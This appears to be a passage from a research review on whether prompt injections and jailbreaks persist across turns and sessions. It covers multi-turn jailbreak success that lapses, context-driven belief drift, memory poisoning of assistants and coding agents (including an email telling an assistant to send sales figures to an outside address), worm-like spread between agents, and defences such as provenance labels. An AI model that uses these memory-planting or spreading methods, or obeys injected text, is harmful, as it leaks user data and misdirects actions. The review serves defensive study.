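If the preference was in the system prompt, the model was doing what developers want, because a system prompt is supposed to apply at turn 10 as much as at turn 1. The finding would then mean that an attacker who can edit the system prompt has lasting control, which few people would dispute. If the text came from a tool or a web page, an effect that lasted ten turns would be much more alarming, because that text should have had no authority at any point.

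Tests with harmless instructions give some idea of what to expect. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) gave two very small models a system prompt instruction to answer only in French and had them write 2,048 tokens. Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed in French throughout in 84% of samples, and the 0.5B version in only 31%. When the researchers artificially increased the 1.5B model's attention to its system prompt and chatted with it in English for eight turns, 90% to 96% of the last three turns were in French. A model can therefore stop following an instruction that is still in its context, and very small models often do so within a single reply. Llama-3.1-8B is several times larger and could plausibly keep to an ordinary system prompt for ten turns.

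Wang argues that kinds of content differ because a false fact contradicts what the model learned in training, whereas training did not teach it which programming language to recommend. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B, but the Qwen models accepted the false fact, so Wang treats self-correction as a tendency of particular models. The persona may fade because, once a model leaves its pirate sign-off out of one reply, that reply becomes an example for the next, though nobody has tested this.

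Evidence from newer models also suggests that a text's content matters more than its presence. *ContextEcho* inserted a short exchange into 34 long coding sessions and measured its effect 51 to 120 assistant messages later. An exchange that combined an instruction on how to reply with a demonstration kept nearly its full effect throughout. The effect of a reminder of the session's original goal faded until the sessions looked much like those with no insertion. The lasting exchange also beat the best of the placebos, which had the same shape but irrelevant content, by 0.91 points on the judge's scale. The inserted texts were harmless, so the experiment didn't test attacks, but it included the control and placebos that the attack studies lack.

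### Successes that lapse

An attack's effect can also end while the attack is still going on. *SEMA-Auto* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) scored multi-turn jailbreaks by two tests, one that requires the last reply to be harmful and one that requires any of the first ten replies to be. In conversations that pass only the second test, the attacker got a harmful reply earlier but was no longer getting one by the end.

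The table shows HarmBench results averaged over five models (GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and two small open models). The last column assumes that both scores come from the same conversations.

| Attack | When the conversation ends | Last reply harmful | Any of the first ten harmful | Successes that lapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA | After seven messages | 67.4% | 83.8% | 20% |
| GOAT | After ten messages | 17.6% | 63.0% | 72% |
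| X-Teaming | When its own judge sees a success, or the budget runs out | 52.2% | 60.1% | 13% |

The figures for single models are more extreme. GOAT got a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B at some point in 66.7% of conversations, but only 5.0% ended with one. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the newest of the five, about 36% of SEMA's successes had lapsed by the seventh message.

The attacker kept sending messages, so this isn't persistence in the strict sense. If anything, that makes the lapses in compliance stronger evidence against a lasting effect, because a model permanently "broken" by one success should have kept complying with someone who kept pushing.

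Judging errors may explain some of the gap between the two success rates, because a judge that looks at ten replies has ten chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly marked 5% of harmless replies as harmful, independently each time, it would count about 40% of entirely harmless conversations as successes, which could account for a good part of GOAT's 63%. The attacker's later messages may also have drifted off the subject, as Feng, Liu and colleagues noticed with untrained attacking models. The last reply would then be harmless because the last request was. They also suggest that continuing after a success can push the model back towards refusal, in which case the attack's effect really would have lapsed. We can't tell from the two success rates how often each of these happened.

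The lapses affect how to interpret other multi-turn results. If an attack stops at its first success, its success rate doesn't measure whether the effect would have lasted into later turns. X-Teaming's small gap probably reflects its stopping rule more than a longer-lasting effect.

### How far conversations shift behaviour without an attack

The second control, a harmless conversation of equal length, is necessary because models answer differently at turn 20 than at turn 1. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their position on a question, gave them a task that filled the context with text, and then asked again.

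Two of the tasks involved no attempt to influence the model. In one, it read political texts of up to 80,000 words. In the other, it researched a political topic on the web and wrote a report. The remaining two tasks were a debate with another model and ten rounds of one-sided persuasion. The table shows how often the model's stated position changed.

| Model | Reading | Research | Debate | Persuasion |
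|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 54.7% | 72.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 24.9% | 27.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 44.4% | 37.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | – | – |
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | – | – |

The reading and research columns are the relevant ones for a persistence test, because those tasks resemble the ordinary work that fills most long conversations. Debate is closer to a mild attack than to a control, since the partner is trying to change the model's mind, though the debate figures are quoted more often. Reading and research also used 51 political survey questions, while debate and persuasion used moral dilemmas and safety questions on which the two models disagreed. Some of GPT-5's large shifts may have been towards caution, since Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused the safety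 questions and then persuaded its partner that they might be harmful.

The researchers also measured the models' actions by giving them tasks in which each choice implied a position. After research, between 8% and 25% of these choices changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% of its stated answers and 23.6% of its actions, so a tester who only asks a model for its opinion can miss most of the change.

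Part of the movement is probably noise. A model that gives its usual answer 95% of the time and the opposite answer 5% of the time will appear to change its mind in

$$2\times0.95\times0.05\approx 9.5\%$$

of cases when someone simply asks twice. That is about the size of most of the research figures, and the main comparison has no condition in which the researchers repeated the question with nothing in between. Noise can't explain everything, though. After reading, the models' stated positions moved towards the politics of the text, and random changes would have had no such direction.

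Geng and colleagues took a selection of topics where Grok 4 had changed its answer 90% of the time after reading conservative texts, and blanked out the 200 sentences closest to each topic. The figure stayed at 90%. They conclude that the broader framing of the text causes most of the change. If they are right, a tester can't make a conversation neutral just by keeping the subject of the later question out of it.

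Stating an opinion on gun control is very different from forwarding a budget to a stranger, so this table doesn't justify subtracting 10% from a jailbreak rate. It does show that the harmless conversation used as a control has to involve the same kind of task as the attack. For GPT-5, two tasks that both fill the context and involve no persuasion produced shifts of 1.7% and 13.5% on the same questions. If an attack unfolds while an assistant reads long documents, the assistant in the control therefore needs to read equally long, harmless documents rather than exchange a few turns of small talk.

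Geng and colleagues asked their second question straight after each task, so they don't know how long the shifts last or whether later conversation undoes them. The attack studies test later turns, but mostly on models from 2023 and 2024.

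## Persistence beyond one conversation

If an assistant saves nothing between conversations, starting a new one ends an attack. Reading an attacker's email, for example, doesn't change the model's weights, so the email doesn't affect the new conversation.

Many assistants do save things. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe this as a cycle that repeats in every session, meaning each conversation or task that starts with an empty context. Before session *t*, the software picks some stored text *c* to add to the user's request *x*. Afterwards it updates the store *M* with a record τ of what happened:

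$$c_t=\rho(M_{t-1},x_t),\qquad M_t=U(M_{t-1},\tau_t)$$

where ρ is the retrieval method and *U* is the update. Text from an email in session 1 can affect session 5 through memory only if *U* saved some form of it and ρ later picked it out.

### How stored text returns

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all remember facts about a user across conversations. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that such assistants usually store these memories as ordinary sentences and add them to the system prompt of each new conversation. But Damianakis and Psounis list automatically extracted memories, along with web pages, among the channels that should have no authority. If an assistant saves a sentence from a stranger's web page as a memory, that sentence can therefore reappear in the system prompt, where it is trusted more than it was on the web page.

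Coding agents have a similar weakness. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent looks for a file of project rules when a session begins and keeps its contents in the prompt throughout its work. If an injection gets the agent to add the attacker's text to that file, the text enters the prompt again in every new session.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, ended a session, discarded its history and kept only the saved state. Planted text always came back when the software loaded it automatically, but only about half the time when the agent had to retrieve it. Most of the failures happened because the agent never ran a search.

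When several agents work together, an injection can also persist through the messages they send each other. One agent may start with a fresh context while another still has the attacker's text and sends it again.

### What the store may contain

Suppose an email contains an instruction for an assistant to send sales figures to an outside address. The assistant might save the email's wording, a summary of the instruction, or a record that no longer looks like an instruction.

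| What the store contains | Example | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The original text | The email's order, copied into a start-up file | The entry matches the email word for word |
| A summary with the same effect | A rule that sales figures go to the outside address | The wording differs, but a reader can still see an order |
| A changed record | A contact entry giving the outside address as the finance team's | The entry gives no order, and the agent acts on it as if the user had supplied it |

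A tester has to inspect the store before and after each session to tell these apart. To show that an entry causes the later behaviour, the tester can delete only that entry and rerun the later session. Yang and colleagues sorted saved text into exact, transformed and fragmentary copies, but their main results combine all three.

In an example from *MemHarmBench* (2026), an agent reads a note about whom to name in future expense summaries and keeps it as a default rule. In a later session, it completes the user's expense summary but names the wrong recipient.

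The best evidence on changed records comes from Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. They wrote 350 pairs of histories in which the same claim came either from the user or from a source that couldn't authorise the later action, and tested seven ways of writing memories on seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, at least one memory lost the limits that its source should have placed on it. On average, the systems dropped 74.0% of the unauthorised claims, kept 8.2% with their limits intact and kept 17.8% without them. About two-thirds of the claims they kept had therefore gained authority they shouldn't have.

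Zhan and colleagues also gave models such memories directly, with the source removed. The models took the action 50.3% of the time when the source hadn't authorised it and 49.4% when it had. They evidently couldn't tell from the text whether the source had authorised the action.

Memory that persists between conversations can introduce errors even without an attacker. In *Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026), two memory products turned a tentative remark about a colleague's promotion into a plain statement of that person's access rights in all ten tests, while a store that kept the original words never did. The experiment was small and used older models, but it suggests that the rewriting step causes the problem.

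### Planted memories in real products

Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant advertising in assistants' memories. Their websites had "Summarize with AI" buttons that opened the visitor's assistant with a message already filled in. The message combined a request for a summary with an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 such messages from 31 companies in links sent by email.

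Microsoft doesn't report how many of these attempts changed a memory or a later recommendation. It also says that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its Copilot assistant. The report is still good evidence that people outside laboratories, including ordinary businesses, are using the technique.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, tested live assistants. A document planted a false memory about the user in 24 of 25 attempts on ChatGPT, 24 of 25 on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 22 of 25 on Kimi K2.6. The researchers chose these attacks from ones that had already succeeded, so the live results show that the attack can work on a real product but don't measure how often it would. In their full laboratory test, attacks planted memories meant to change Claude's later actions only 6.5% of the time.

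### One planted text over many sessions

Yang and colleagues ran the most detailed controlled test. They put attacker text in one tool result during the first session, then let an agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna continue with ordinary tasks. The main test compared five memory systems across 93 runs of 3 to 35 sessions. The last column gives the results when the researchers tuned the attacker text to the memory system.

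| Memory system | Text saved | Retrieved in later tasks | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Later tasks affected, tuned text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% | 21.0% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% | 29.8% |

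The systems usually saved the injected text, but they differed much more in how often they retrieved it. Even when the text was retrieved, the agent usually did its ordinary task. With Letta, the attack affected a small share of runs and nearly as large a share of tasks, so it probably affected most of the later tasks in those runs.

The main tables have no runs without planted text, but the other figures partly make up for this. The overall rate must equal

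$$P(\text{act})=P(\text{ret})\,P(\text{act}\mid\text{ret})+P(\text{no ret})\,P(\text{act}\mid\text{no ret})$$

where "ret" means that the system retrieved the text. For A-MEM, the paper gives 23.4% as the rate after retrieval, and 0.898 × 0.234 is already 0.210, the whole of the effect. The same holds for the other four systems. Unless the researchers obtained the 23.4% by dividing the other two figures, the agent never did what the attacker wanted when the text was absent.

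In longer runs of up to 60 sessions covering several kinds of work, the effect faded on four systems but stayed at about 15% of tasks on Letta, more than 30 sessions after the injection. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, no later task was affected on Letta, and the rate on the other four fell to between 1.5% and 5.3%. A test that starts with an empty memory can therefore greatly overstate the risk to a long-standing user.

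The content of the planted text also matters. Across 486 cases and five models, Xie and colleagues' planted text affected a later session 41.9% of the time on average. The success rate was 73.6% for false facts, 35.5% for changed actions and only 6.8% for changed preferences. This is nearly the reverse of Wang's result within single conversations, where preferences lasted best. The tasks may explain the difference. Wang's false fact contradicted general knowledge, while Xie and colleagues' false facts concerned shop or bank records, which a model has no independent knowledge of. Their planted preferences also had to displace criteria that the agent already had.

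### Spread between agents

An injection can spread if it makes one agent pass the injected text to others. *AgentWorm* (2026) demonstrates this with agents that save the attacker's instruction in a start-up file and then repeat it in shared channels. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) also uses saved files, but with agents built on different software. It reviews two earlier demonstrations as well: Morris II, which spread through AI applications, and Prompt Infection, which spread through direct messages between models.

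All four are laboratory results. They show that spread is possible, but the rate in use would depend on how agents are connected. If each compromised agent reaches *n* others and each of those has a chance *p* of being compromised, the number grows only while

$$np>1$$

With ten contacts, *p* has to exceed 10%. Rewording also limits spread. When agents in *AgentWorm* rewrote the message before passing it on, the instruction lost some of its meaning at each step, although a filter looking for exact text was less likely to catch it.

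### Deleting memories

Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Users will probably spot a strange rule about an unfamiliar company this way, but they are less likely to spot a changed record, which may look like any other contact detail.

Deleting one entry may also leave copies of the instruction, because an agent that acts on planted text can save a note about what it did, and that note can reintroduce the instruction later. In Yang and colleagues' main test, such notes were involved in 18% to 40% of the retrievals, depending on the memory system. These copies were all in one agent's memory.

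Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, tested whether agents could repair their own memory. Across 310 cases and 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, malicious content entered memory 84.2% of the time. When asked to clean up, the agents succeeded in 56.1% of the poisoned cases, meaning they removed or neutralised the malicious content and kept all the required harmless memories. In the remaining 44%, they may have left the bad entry in place or lost good ones, which are very different problems for a user.

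*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that cutting old text, summarising it and ranking memories by relevance did not reliably remove stored instructions.

### Recording where text came from

If a system records the source of every memory, a developer can delete everything that came from a malicious document. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested this over 60 simulated sessions of office work. After an attempt to withdraw the documents that the saved planted items came from, 67% to 93% of those items remained when the system had no source records, and none remained when it did. Motwani didn't measure how many harmless memories were also deleted.

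Source records can also prevent harm before anyone notices the attack. Motwani planted 150 items per model and compared the results with no defence, with source labels the model could see, and with labels the surrounding software enforced. When the software enforced the labels, an untrusted memory couldn't trigger a payment or send data unless the user confirmed the action.

| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
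|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The figures are the shares of planted items that later caused a wrong action. Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models, but they depend on the model following them, which could change with an update. The planted texts were simple and didn't adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker may succeed even where the figure is zero. In a different set-up, Zhan and colleagues' saved labels cut unauthorised actions from 16.9% to 0% with almost no change in ordinary task success.

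Labels that record where text came from have to stay with it as it passes through tools and summaries. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) describes a defence that blocked a false claim from the web every time, but failed every time the same claim arrived through a tool the agent trusted. Tracing the claim to its original source reduced the attack's success rate to zero again. *MemLineage* (2026) applies this tracing to summaries and blocks only sensitive actions that depend on an untrusted source, so the agent can still use the rest of its memory.

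### Asking the user to confirm

Suppliers do change their bank details by email, so a system that ignored all outside information would often be wrong. Checking with the user lets correct details through. In Motwani's test with no attacks, the enforced defence required one exchange with the user for each of 15 legitimate outside facts across 105 requests, or about 14%. After that, the system treated the fact as if the user had supplied it and required no further confirmation.

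Labels without enforcement were more annoying to users when the model was careful. When the software merged the user's answer with older, untrusted notes, the answer became untrusted too, and the model asked again. More than half of Gemini 3.8 Flash's exchanges with the user were about questions the user had already answered.

The protection also depends on the user's attention. The 5% for Llama in the table is based on a simulated user who approves one bad request in ten. It rises to 15% when the user approves half of them. Real users may do worse, particularly if they check new bank details against the same email that supplied them.

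Giving agents a separate source to check works better than telling them to distrust their memory. Kwon gave agents a false memory of someone's access rights and a reliable staff directory that contradicted it. The three models tested followed the directory every time, without asking anyone. When agents had only the memory, telling them to distrust it made them refer every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.
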